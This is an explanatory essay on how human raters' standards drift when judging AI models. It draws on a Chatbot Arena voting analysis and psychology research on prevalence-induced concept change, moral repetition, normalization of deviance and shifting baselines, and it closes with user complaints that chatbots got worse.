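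What raters see just before they score a chatbot can affect the score. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) reports that raters who saw an anchor value gave scores closer to it than raters who saw none. The anchor is a number on the scale the rater is about to use, so it bears much more directly on the score than an unrelated answer from the previous battle does.

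Rejections also did not jump consistently when a new best model arrived on Arena. They fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024 and rose by about 5 points when GPT-4o appeared that May. If the standard is a slowly moving average, it would not produce a reliable jump on such dates, but the mixed results also don't show that any particular release raised the standard.

### Harder prompts

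More demanding prompts seem to explain little of the rise. Arena's voters write their own prompts, and the log records each prompt's language, whether it involved code or math, and seven tags for difficulty, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge, but not its text. One language model assigned all the tags afterward, using the same criteria for prompts from 2023 and 2024. When Chen and colleagues accounted for these features, the rise shrank only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. It was 1.30 points a month on easy, single-question prompts in English, and it appeared in each of the seven most common languages.

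The ideal test would hold the prompt fixed. The closest available test used prompts that recurred very often on the site and gave an estimated rise of 1.61 points a month, but it had so few votes that the result is also compatible with no rise. Chen and colleagues also calculated that, under a commonly used assumption, the unrecorded features of prompts would have to be tied to the trend 36 times as strongly as the recorded ones to explain it away. That number depends heavily on how much of the variation in votes a complete description of the prompts could account for. The recorded features account for about 2%. If a complete description could account for 10%, the factor drops to 2.7.

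Other data show that the concern is serious. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, a period that overlaps with the busiest part of the Arena log. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Users' sentences, whose length is a rough sign of how complex their requests were, became about 50% longer.

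Yet Hicke and Tomlinson found that the complexity of a person's messages grew by only 6–10% over their time with Copilot, and that most of the overall shift came from new users with different habits. If Arena's voters behaved similarly, harder prompts could explain part of the harshness among newcomers but would explain it less well among regulars. The comparison is loose because trends differ between sites. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, users' English sentences became slightly shorter.

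People also adjust their prompts to the model they have, which difficulty tags may miss. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, ran two experiments with 3,750 people using the image generator DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. In one, participants tried to reproduce a target picture, and those with DALL-E 3 did better. Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 produced only about half of the improvement, so the other half came from people writing prompts that suited the better model. When participants designed a logo instead, with no target to match, the change in prompts accounted for only about 7% of the gain.

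An Arena voter who uses a newer assistant every day may write prompts that suit it, such as long lists of requirements, even without knowing which models will answer. An older model may handle these prompts badly, and the voter would then reject its answers without having raised any standard. Of the explanations that don't involve a change in the judges' standards, this seems the hardest to rule out with the data in the log.

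### Changes in the models' settings and the website

To check whether the frozen models' settings had changed, Chen and colleagues separately analyzed groups of models that different organizations ran in different ways. Rejections rose by 1.41 points a month for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots and by 2.12 for pairs of models with public weights, so a change by one company could not have caused both increases.

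They also checked the length of answers for signs of hidden changes, since a new instruction or a lower length limit would often affect it. Only eight of the 40 models they checked met their strict rule for stable length. Answers from one Llama 3 model grew by 5.9% a month, while those from one GPT-4 snapshot shrank by 4%. Changes in the prompts could have caused some of this, but it is less certain that the other 32 models were "frozen". When both models in a pair were stable, rejections still rose by 1.16 points a month. That is about a third less than the main figure, but these pairs also cover different models and months, so the gap doesn't measure how much changes in settings contributed.

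The website also changed during the period, with the public code for Arena's voting page showing 56 revisions, 11 of them major. A redesign that made the rejection button more prominent would cause a sudden jump, so Chen and colleagues measured the trend only between revisions. The trend was 2.61 points a month between major revisions and 1.03 between revisions of any size. On average, the jumps at major revisions were no larger than those at 36 comparison dates without a major revision.

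On August 7, 2024, in the last week of the log, Arena's daily traffic rose by nearly a third, and rejections of frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points. People's standards probably didn't change that much in a few days, so a more likely cause is a sudden change in who was voting or what they asked. Excluding that week, the main trend is 1.56 points a month.

Rejections also rose significantly for seventeen of the eighteen models that people had judged often enough to examine individually. The trend in votes on the other models could largely predict each model's increase, and adjusting for that trend removed most of it. A fault in one model's settings would not raise rejections across so many models, but a general change in prompts would, so this result does not establish that the judges changed.

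### What the voting log leaves open

The theory is about exposure to better models, but nobody measured exposure outside Arena. Chen and colleagues found that verdicts grew harsher as the models on the site improved. But quality rose in an almost perfectly straight line over time, with a correlation of 0.99, so anything else that grew steadily during those months would fit the votes equally well. News coverage of AI mistakes and raters' skill at spotting invented facts might both have grown this way. To separate a higher threshold from closer scrutiny, Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws, which would show whether later raters notice more flaws or forgive fewer.

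The identifiers are another weak point because they come from network addresses, which several people can share. Hicke and Tomlinson tracked people in WildChat by network address and treated the results with caution. They first removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 addresses that appeared to belong to shared networks. If a university's students all vote on Arena from one address, a change in which students are voting will look like one voter becoming stricter. This problem affects even the test of the same identifier on the same pair.

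Arena's visitors also choose to compare chatbots and probably notice new releases sooner than most people, so their standards may have risen faster than the general public's. Paid raters, who work from written guidelines, might have steadier standards, or theirs might drift differently. Standards don't always rise. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online job market where average feedback scores climbed for years without a matching improvement in the work.

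The log ends in August 2024, before the models people now use existed. Chen and colleagues leave open whether standards kept rising at the same pace after that. If adaptation-level theory is right, ratings of unchanged models in later votes should fall fastest when new models improve fastest, and level off if progress slows.

### Experiments that expose people to AI first

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the effect of exposure to a stronger AI system from the effect of time passing. One group would use a strong system and another a weaker one for the same tasks, and then everyone would rate the same saved answers. The raters would pick the better answer in each pair and say whether each one was acceptable. A second round of ratings later would show whether any difference between the groups lasted.

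Most existing experiments have not measured whether better models raise the standard for unchanged ones. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the best-known experiments, by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. They listed 20 human traits, ten that AI seemed to share, such as using logic and language, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality or holding beliefs. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential than those who had read about trees. Santoro and Monin called this the "AI Effect" and found it again in further experiments, including one in which they simply told people that AI was improving.

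The result shows that news of AI progress can shift a standard that people apply right afterwards. But that standard was what makes someone human, and nobody in the experiment judged an AI's work. The motive is probably different too. Santoro and Monin suspected that people were protecting their sense of being special, which has little to do with whether a chatbot's answer is good enough. They had also expected readers of the AI article to call logic and language less essential to being human, as people might if they discounted whatever machines had mastered, but Simmons reports that this did not happen.

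In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. They leave open whether people who now use such tools every day would react the same way. Their finding and the Arena finding probably reflect different processes, because a single article produced the effect immediately, while a single strong opponent on Arena produced none.

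People rate a story lower when they learn that an AI wrote it. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, published by PsyPost, describes five attempts to weaken this effect by having participants first read about the impressive abilities of machines or meet an AI with a name and a gender. Neither approach reliably changed the effect. This is a weak test of whether standards rise, because readers with higher standards might mark down every story by the same amount, which would leave the gap between stories labeled as AI-written and other stories unchanged.

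Exposure can also draw judgments closer together. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes research in which people who had encountered AI with humanlike emotions rated humans as less human. The researchers attribute this to people mentally grouping the two together, so that their lower opinion of machines carried over to humans. By the same logic, someone who has just used an excellent chatbot might think better of chatbots in general and rate an older one more generously. The slightly milder votes that followed strong battles on Arena would fit that explanation, but a difference of a quarter of a percentage point is very weak evidence.

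## How rare or familiar faults change what counts as harmful

As AI systems improve, the people who check them for safety see fewer harmful replies. If those people judge harm partly by comparison, a mildly bad reply will stand out more once the very bad ones have gone. They would then judge replies more strictly, and the reported rate of violations would fall more slowly than the real one. Experience can also make people more lenient. Someone who sees a fault every day may stop being bothered by it, and an organization that has lived with one for years may come to treat it as normal.

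The evidence for both effects comes from psychology and the study of organizations. Participants in the experiments judged colored dots, faces, research proposals and news headlines. None were AI safety raters or content moderators, so applying the results to safety teams is an inference.

### Concepts that widen when instances become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with Harvard students. In the first, each student saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For half of the students, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the color range throughout. For the others, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then shrank until it reached 6% at dot 351 and stayed there. The students got no feedback on their answers.

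The students who kept seeing an even mix judged each color the same way at the end as at the beginning. When blue dots became rare, students started to call dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue". Levari and colleagues named this widening of what counts as blue *prevalence-induced concept change*.

Parducci's range–frequency formula predicts such a shift. Put the most purple dot at 0 and the bluest at 1, and take a slightly purple dot at 0.4. With an even mix, it is bluer than 40% of the dots, so $R$ and $F$ are both 0.4 and, with $w = 0.5$, $J$ is 0.4. When 94% of the dots come from the purple half, the same dot is bluer than 75% of them, so $F$ rises to 0.75 and $J$ to 0.58. A person who calls a dot blue whenever $J$ exceeds 0.5 would now call this one blue. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites a later experiment by Levari that supports this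 explanation. When he also stretched the range of the rare category, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, the effect shrank or disappeared.

The other six studies tried to remove the effect, reverse it or find it in other kinds of judgment.

| Study | Students analyzed | Items per student | What was new | Result when the mix changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 dots | The basic design | "Blue" widened |
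| 2 | 39 | 1,000 dots | A warning that blue dots would become rarer | "Blue" widened |
| 3 | 91 | 800 dots | An instruction to stay consistent, with or without a cash prize | "Blue" widened |
| 4 | 37 | 800 dots | A sudden drop in blue dots for some students | "Blue" widened equally after sudden and gradual drops |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 dots | Blue dots became more common | "Blue" narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | 800 faces | Students judged whether a person was a threat | "Threat" widened |
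| 7 | 84 | 240 research proposals | Students judged whether to allow a study | Students rejected more ambiguous proposals |

Offering money weakened the effect but did not remove it. In the third study, Levari and colleagues offered $10 to each of the five most consistent students. In their statistical model, the shift among students offered this prize was about 30% smaller than among students given no special instructions. Students who were asked to be consistent but offered no money shifted somewhat more than those given no special instructions.

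The seventh study is the closest to safety rating. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected short proposals for experiments on people. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, using scores that other people gave them online. In one ambiguous proposal, participants would be given a plant that causes itching and told that it relieves itching. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students rejected ambiguous proposals that they would have approved at the start.

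Widening a concept is sometimes appropriate. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. A company may reasonably hold its models to a stricter standard as they improve. But if raters tighten the standard without noticing, comparing their new violation rate with the old one is misleading.

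The effect also has limits that the formula does not explain. Albrecht and Spektor report that it appears when people judge the body size of women but not of men. They suggest that stereotypes and other prior knowledge may determine which concepts shift. If so, a result for dots or research proposals may not apply to every category in a safety policy.

### Older adults shift less

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) repeated the dots and ethics tasks with 60 people aged 18 to 35 and 60 people aged 60 or over. Both groups widened their idea of blue as blue dots became rare, but the older group widened it less. For a dot one third of the way from purple to blue, the share of younger adults who called it blue rose from 19% in the first 200 trials to 73% in the last 200, while the share of older adults rose from 30% to 58%.

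In the ethics task, younger adults again became stricter as unethical proposals became rare. This replicates the original result, although Levari worked on both studies. Older adults showed no statistically significant shift, and the difference between the age groups was significant.

Devine and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that older adults tend to repeat their earlier answers. The researchers fitted a model that predicts each answer from the current item and fading records of past items and past answers. Past answers influenced older adults more in the dots task, but there was no notable age difference in the ethics task. The second explanation is that older adults answer more slowly. They took about 2.4 seconds longer over each proposal, and in the original studies by Levari and colleagues, the effect was smallest in the ethics task, where students also answered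 most slowly.

Later work favors the second explanation. *Less Prevalence-induced Concept Change in Older Adults* combines modeling with further experiments and attributes the age difference to response times. If that is right, young raters who work slowly might be as steady as older ones, and a company could reduce drift by giving its raters more time. In the dots task, the older group's answers for one color still moved by 28 percentage points, so Ammalainen and Eppinger make too strong a claim for that task when they describe older adults as not susceptible to the effect in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*.

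These results show how much people's standards shift during a task, not whether older and younger people rate AI outputs differently to begin with. The older participants were also born decades earlier, so birth cohort rather than age could account for some of the difference.

### Feedback can reverse the shift

Earlier research on airport screeners and radiologists, who also look for rare things, found the opposite problem. People miss more targets when targets are uncommon, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In a 2007 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. People missed considerably more weapons when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because they became less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon.

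Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the two lines of research disagreed because of feedback. They analyzed data from 51 online participants who each judged two series of 600 dots. In both series, blue dots made up half of the first 200 and a tenth of the remaining 400. In one series but not the other, participants learned after each answer whether it was correct. Without feedback, they called more of the ambiguous dots blue when blue became rare, as Levari and colleagues had found, but with feedback they called fewer of them blue.

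A numerical example shows why. Suppose someone calls 10% of blue dots purple and 10% of purple dots blue. If 500 of 1,000 dots are blue, the person makes 50 mistakes of each kind. If only 100 are blue, the person calls 10 blue dots purple but 90 purple dots blue. Most corrections would then be for wrongly saying "blue", so the person would learn to say it less.

Without feedback, the person knows only how often they answer "blue", which has dropped from 500 times to 180. Lyu and colleagues propose that people take such a drop as a sign that they have become too strict about what counts as blue, and loosen their standard to compensate.

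A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results, except that people who did the series with feedback first showed no widening in the later series without it. They seemed to carry over the cautious standard they had just learned, which is useful to know for anyone who trains raters.

However, when feedback made people cautious, they also missed some items that clearly belonged to the rare category. Lyu and colleagues think that people may also decide too quickly when targets are rare. For a safety team, passing an obviously dangerous reply would be worse than flagging a harmless one.

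Concepts do not always widen when feedback is removed. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners showed the low-prevalence effect with feedback and no shift in either direction without it. The examiners were experts at a well-defined task, and trained safety raters' judgments might be just as stable.

Albrecht and Spektor found that a small neural network behaved like the people who received feedback. They trained it on correctly labeled items, with one category becoming rare halfway through. When they tested it on a set in which that category was rare, it recognized only 61% of the rare items, although 99% of the items it placed in that category belonged there. They conclude that learning from a sequence of examples is not enough to produce the widening effect seen in people. The comparison with people who received feedback is an inference, but a natural one because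 the network learned from correct answers.

### Wrongdoing that becomes familiar

In these experiments, the items varied and the bad ones became rare. Safety raters can also see the same fault repeatedly. In experiments published in 2022, the psychologist Daniel Effron found that people judge a misdeed less harshly when they have read about it before. He called this the *moral repetition effect*.

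Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether this happens outside the laboratory. For 15 days they sent news headlines about companies' misconduct to the phones of 607 American adults. In one, a flight attendant had slapped a crying baby. On the sixteenth day, participants rated how unethical the behavior was in eight headlines they had already received and eight new ones, all of them false.

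On a scale from 0 to 100, the familiar misdeeds scored 79.4 and the new ones 80.9. The difference of about 1.4 points was statistically significant but small, at 0.12 standard deviations. In comparable laboratory experiments, where only minutes separated the readings, the difference was about 3 points, or 0.25 standard deviations.

Each additional reading lowered ratings by less than the one before. Ratings fell by 0.8 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of readings, so a second reading lowers the rating by about 0.55 points, and sixteen readings lower it by 2.2. If the same curve continues that far, a rater who has seen a fault hundreds of times would become only slightly more lenient after another hundred.

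People also felt less angry about the familiar misdeeds and found them less unusual. Both changes were linked to milder ratings, the drop in anger more strongly. But they thought the familiar headlines were more likely to be true, rating them 51 out of 100 on average, compared with 47 for the new ones. By analogy, a safety rater could become more certain that a fault is real while caring less about it.

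Repetition can also suggest that other people are outraged, which might make someone judge more harshly. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, tested this in five experiments with 3,939 participants. Repetition usually still made people more lenient when several news outlets or social media users had reported a misdeed. When one experiment told participants that each repeated misdeed had drawn over a million negative reactions, repetition still dulled their feelings but no longer lowered their condemnation.

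The supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* gives the size of the effect in several settings:

- In two of Effron's earlier experiments, with 1,261 people in total, repetition lowered ratings by 3.1 points.
- When each reading came from a different news outlet, it lowered the ratings of 1,003 people by 1.9 points.
- When each came from a different social media user, it lowered the ratings of 807 people by 3.1 points.

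A change of this size would rarely lead a rater to pass something they would otherwise have flagged. In the social media experiment, different people's ratings of the same headline had a standard deviation of roughly 27 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve and a rater flagged everything above a fixed score, a drop of 3 points would change at most about five verdicts in a hundred. The evidence therefore supports the claim that individual raters become slightly less severe, but it does not show that familiarity alone would make a team stop reporting a fault.

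### How an organization comes to accept a fault

An organization can lower its standards much further than that. The best-known account is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew members, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. NASA had known about problems with these seals for years.

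Vaughan called the process that led to the launch the *normalization of deviance*. In a repeated cycle, engineers found a sign of danger in the seals, NASA formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. At the next review, engineers compared the new damage with what NASA had accepted last time, so the limit of acceptable damage could move a little with each flight without anyone having to approve the whole change at once.

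Suppose NASA had first tolerated damage of 1 on some scale, and at each later review accepted damage up to 20% worse than it had accepted before. After ten reviews the limit would be 6.2, although no single increase would have looked reckless. A fixed limit of 1.2 would have stopped the increases at the second review.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk because its repairs seemed to work and the shuttle kept coming back. Each safe return showed only that the damage had not yet caused a disaster. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers warned about the low temperatures but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

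Vaughan attributes the launch to the organization and its culture. She told Times Higher Education that it resulted from an "institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger". PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary by a patient safety site, adds that groups kept what they knew to themselves and that people explained away unwelcome test results. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan uses the case to question whether the threat of punishment prevents misconduct. The threat depends on people knowingly weighing the consequences of breaking a rule, which they don't do if they believe they are following the rules.

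Unlike Effron's experiments, Vaughan's account reconstructs one organization's decisions from documents and archives, without a comparison group, so it cannot establish how often or how quickly normalization happens. It does show how standards can fall even when people read the evidence carefully and record each decision. Anger need not be involved, and a new employee who had never seen the fault would inherit the lowered standard.

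### A safety team whose violation rate falls from 20% to 2%

Suppose a safety team checks 1,000 replies a month. At first, 200 are violations, 100 are borderline and 700 are harmless. The team flags every violation and 20 of the borderline replies, and reports a rate of 22%. A year later the model has improved, and only 20 replies are violations, while 100 are still borderline and 880 are harmless. The rate the team reports now depends on whether its standard has changed.

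| The team's standard after a year | Violations flagged, of 20 | Borderline replies flagged, of 100 | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 | 20 | 4.0% |
| Stricter, as when people judge without feedback | 20 | 60 | 8.0% |
| More lenient, as when people judge with feedback | 16 | 5 | 2.1% |

The stricter standard makes the model's improvement look much smaller than it was. To hide the improvement entirely, the team would have to flag all the borderline replies and 100 harmless ones, which is hard to imagine. The lenient team reports a fall of about 90%, which happens to match the real fall in violations, but it misses four violations, so a plausible trend doesn't prove that the raters are judging well.

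The invented figures in the table probably make the stricter team's shift too large. In the dots experiment, the share of blue fell by 44 percentage points, whereas this team's share of violations falls by 18. If items are spread evenly within each category, range–frequency theory predicts that the shift in $J$ for a borderline item is proportional to that fall, so the team's shift should be about two fifths as large as the students'. The students also saw hundreds of dots in one sitting, while the team's violations decline over a year, and nobody in these experiments judged items that were days or months apart.

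Raters are most likely to become stricter when they judge many varied replies quickly and never learn which of their verdicts were right. Asking them to be consistent probably won't prevent this. A few examples in the guidelines may not either, since Lyu and colleagues found that showing people examples beforehand did not change the direction of the shift. A detailed rulebook might work better, because the students had no written definition of "blue" or "unethical", but these experiments did not test one.

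Raters who regularly hear about their mistakes are more likely to miss violations, because when violations are rare, most of those mistakes will be false alarms. A rater who searches a long transcript for one dangerous sentence, like an airport screener searching a bag, may also give up too soon. Lyu and colleagues suggest adding cases with known answers, which would provide some feedback and make targets less rare, but they note that the effects of partial or delayed feedback are unknown.

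The prediction changes again when a fault recurs. Suppose the model often gives medical doses without a warning. Effron's results suggest that raters will mind this a little less after the first few cases, unless something reminds them how seriously other people take it. The larger danger comes when the company reviews the fault, finds no reported injuries and releases the next version anyway. If the next review starts from that decision, the raters' guidelines may no longer count the fault as a violation.

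Both kinds of drift can occur in the same team. The raters might start flagging mild rudeness and stop flagging missing warnings. If each change affected 30 replies, the overall rate of flagged replies would stay the same, even though the raters were flagging different faults. Separate counts for each type of fault would reveal this shift, but not whether the model or the raters had changed.

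## How people compare present models with remembered ones

People who join an organization after its standards have fallen have no memory of the old ones to compare with. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly (1995) argued that this had happened in his own profession. Each generation of fisheries scientists, he argued, treats the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and the new scientists take the smaller stocks as normal.

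If a fish stock shrinks by 20% during each scientist's career, only 33% of it remains after five successive careers, yet each scientist has seen only a fifth of the stock they started with disappear. Pauly wanted his field to take old anecdotes about huge catches more seriously because they were often the only record of what earlier generations had seen.

### Generational and personal amnesia

A baseline can shift in two ways. In *generational amnesia*, newcomers never knew the earlier state. In *personal amnesia*, people lived through the change but have forgotten it, and believe things were always as they are now.

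The best-known field evidence for the generational kind comes from a survey of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. When asked what had once been plentiful but was now depleted, the old fishers listed five times as many species as the young ones did, and four times as many places to fish. They had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day. Few young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common. Older fishers have had more days at sea on which to make a record catch, so some gap in best catches would appear even if stocks had been steady, but probably not one this large.

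Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, set two conditions for establishing a shifting baseline. The environment must really have changed, and people's perceptions must differ by age or experience in a way that matches the change. Old people's stories of better days are not enough by themselves, because if the environment has not changed, the stories may be a *memory illusion*, in which people remember a change that never happened.

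| What records show | What experienced people report | What newcomers report | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Decline | Little or no decline | Generational amnesia |
| Decline | Little or no decline | Little or no decline | Personal amnesia among the experienced |
| No change | Decline | No decline | Memory illusion |

Britain's good bird records make it a suitable place to apply these conditions. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) reports a large online survey about ten species that found evidence of a shifting baseline. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) describes the pattern as mostly generational. A few participants showed personal amnesia, remembering no change even though they had a good idea of how common the birds were now. For the house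 sparrow and the tree pipit, older people judged the decline more accurately and were more willing to support conservation, so a shifted baseline may affect what people ask for as well as what they notice.

The effect does not appear everywhere. Researchers found no significant effect of experience on how common managers of British nature reserves thought six bird species were or should be. Managers may be able to check their impressions against counts, which most fishers cannot do.

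*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies with 77 measures of how people perceive environmental change. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction. This was true of 22 out of 23 measures for depleted resources such as fish, but only 24 out of 31 for climate change. The review counted directions without regard to the size of each study or effect, so it shows that the pattern is common but not how strong it is. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did, while other studies found almost no difference between ages.

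Most of these studies also lacked detailed records of past conditions, so they could not fully rule out a memory illusion. Soga and Gaston doubt that it had much influence, because nearly all the research took place where nature really was deteriorating. Their argument does not apply when nobody knows whether the thing people complain about has changed.

### Why the past can look better than it was

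Adults have complained about the young for more than two thousand years. *Kids these days* (Protzko and Schooler, 2019) reports five studies of this habit. In the first three, 3,458 American adults compared today's children with those of their own childhood. On average, the adults thought children had become less respectful of their elders and less fond of reading, but not less intelligent.

People saw more decline in whatever they were good at. Those who recognized more authors' names on a test were more likely to think that children had stopped enjoying reading, and those with larger vocabularies were more likely to think that children were getting less intelligent. American intelligence scores had in fact been rising. Protzko and Schooler propose that people who excel at something notice when others fall short of them. They also propose that people project their present selves onto the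 past, so that someone who loves reading now remembers their childhood peers as loving it too.

A fourth study supported the claim about memory. The more people enjoyed reading now, the more they remembered their childhood friends enjoying it. People who scored well on the author test but did not especially enjoy reading did not remember their friends this way, which is hard to explain if the memories were accurate.

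In the fifth study, Protzko and Schooler gave 1,500 people the author test and told each of them, at random, that they had scored in the top or bottom 15%. Those told they had done badly remembered enjoying reading less as children, and this memory made them slightly less critical of children today. The indirect effect was only 0.009 in standardized units, and the feedback had no detectable direct effect. Protzko and Schooler take the lack of a direct effect as evidence against a rival explanation, that people who think highly of themselves set higher standards. The experiment shows that memory can contribute to the complaint, but the effect is too small to show that memory is the main cause.

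The pattern also varies from trait to trait. *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* (Protzko and Schooler, 2022) found that older adults judged today's children significantly more harshly than younger adults did on nine of ten traits. But contrary to prediction, people who considered themselves self-sufficient were no more likely than others to think that children had become less self-sufficient.

The largest study of perceived decline, *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023), concerns morality. It draws on 177 questions that pollsters asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people were becoming more or less moral. On 84% of the questions, a majority saw decline, and people in 2019 were about as likely to see it as people in 1949. In one of the paper's own surveys, 347 Americans rated on a seven-point scale how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were.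 The average was 4.28 for 2020, 4.89 for the year the participant turned 20, and 5.20 for the year the participant was born. People of every age saw the same decline per year, so older people saw more in total only because they were looking back over more years.

Mastroianni and Gilbert then examined 107 questions about the present, such as whether respondents had recently been mugged or had let a stranger go ahead of them in line. Pollsters had put these questions to about 4.5 million Americans over 55 years. The answers barely changed, and the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of their variance on average. People reported decline when they compared the present with a remembered past, but successive surveys that asked people only about their own present showed no such decline.

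Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the difference by combining two known biases. People hear more about bad behavior than good, and bad memories fade faster. Suppose someone learns of 60 bad acts and 40 good ones every year, so the present looks 40% good. Fifteen years later, they have forgotten two thirds of that year's bad acts and a quarter of its good ones, which leaves 20 bad and 30 good. The past therefore looks 60% good, although people's behavior has not changed.

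If this explanation is right, the illusion should weaken where people hear mostly good things or have no memories at all. In one survey, participants thought that people they knew personally had become kinder and more honest since 2005, but that people in general had become less so. In another, participants saw no decline before their own birth, rating people at 5.14 for twenty years before it and 5.13 for their birth year. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that these results make their mechanism plausible but don't show that it causes the illusion.

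Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* disputes the claim that morality has held steady. Most of the questions about the present cover only about 2000 to 2015, a short period for detecting moral decline. The critique also objects to the statistics. On one long-running question, the share of Americans who thought other people were trustworthy fell from about 45% to 30% over about fifty years, but the change counted as negligible under Mastroianni and Gilbert's method because the year explained only 0.8% of the variance.

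The arithmetic supports this objection. If the share of people giving a particular answer falls steadily from 45% to 30%, and pollsters survey the same number of people each year, the year explains only 0.8% of the variance in individual answers. Almost all the variation is between people who answered in the same year, but a 15-point fall still matters. The same is true of AI ratings, which vary so much between individuals that a large change in the average over time can explain very little of the variance.

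Astral Codex Ten offers another reason why people think moral decline began around the time they were born. People absorb the moral standards of their youth, and later generations do worse by those standards partly because they are trying to meet different ones. Someone who learned in the 1940s that morality meant going to church and staying chaste could remember the past accurately and still see decline, because they and younger people disagree about what to measure.

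Mastroianni and Gilbert anticipated a related problem, that people may adapt to what they are rating. If people in Los Angeles called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, the traffic could still have changed. They respond that most of their questions named specific behavior. Ratings of chatbots rarely do, which leaves them open to this problem. In Arena's log, for example, the overall share of "both are bad" votes ended close to where it began, although the models had become much better.

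### Complaints that a model got worse

A user who says a chatbot "got worse" is comparing its current answer with earlier answers they remember, which may not be typical.

A chatbot's answers vary in quality even when the model stays the same. If a user has received ten answers and remembers only the best, the next answer from the same model has a one in eleven chance of beating it, so the user will probably be disappointed. Disappointments may also matter more than pleasant surprises, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which falling short of expectations affected satisfaction more than exceeding them did.

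Other biases could work in the same direction. Users may forget a model's early blunders but remember the first time it fixed a difficult bug. On social media, they may read more about other people's bad answers than good ones. If people project their present selves onto the past, a user who now asks hard questions may forget that they used to ask easier ones. These are inferences from psychological research on morality and childhood, which did not include chatbot users.

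Users are sometimes right that a model has changed. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. According to *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be*, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 84% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's rate of helpful replies to improper requests, such as how to make money by breaking the law, fell from 21% to 5%. A safety rater would have considered this an improvement, but a user who wanted such help would have found the new version worse.

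The prime number result does not show that GPT-4 became worse at mathematics. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that becomes more inclined to answer "not prime" will score worse on such a test even if it knows no less. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the models did far better. They distinguished a model's *capability*, which is what it can do with the right prompt, from its *behavior*, which is how it responds to a given prompt. The test showed a change in behavior, which can be reason enough for users to complain if their usual prompts no longer work.

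The faults behind the complaints about Claude in August and September 2025 were harder to find. Anthropic confirmed that three bugs had intermittently lowered the quality of answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted it had overlooked the problems for too long.

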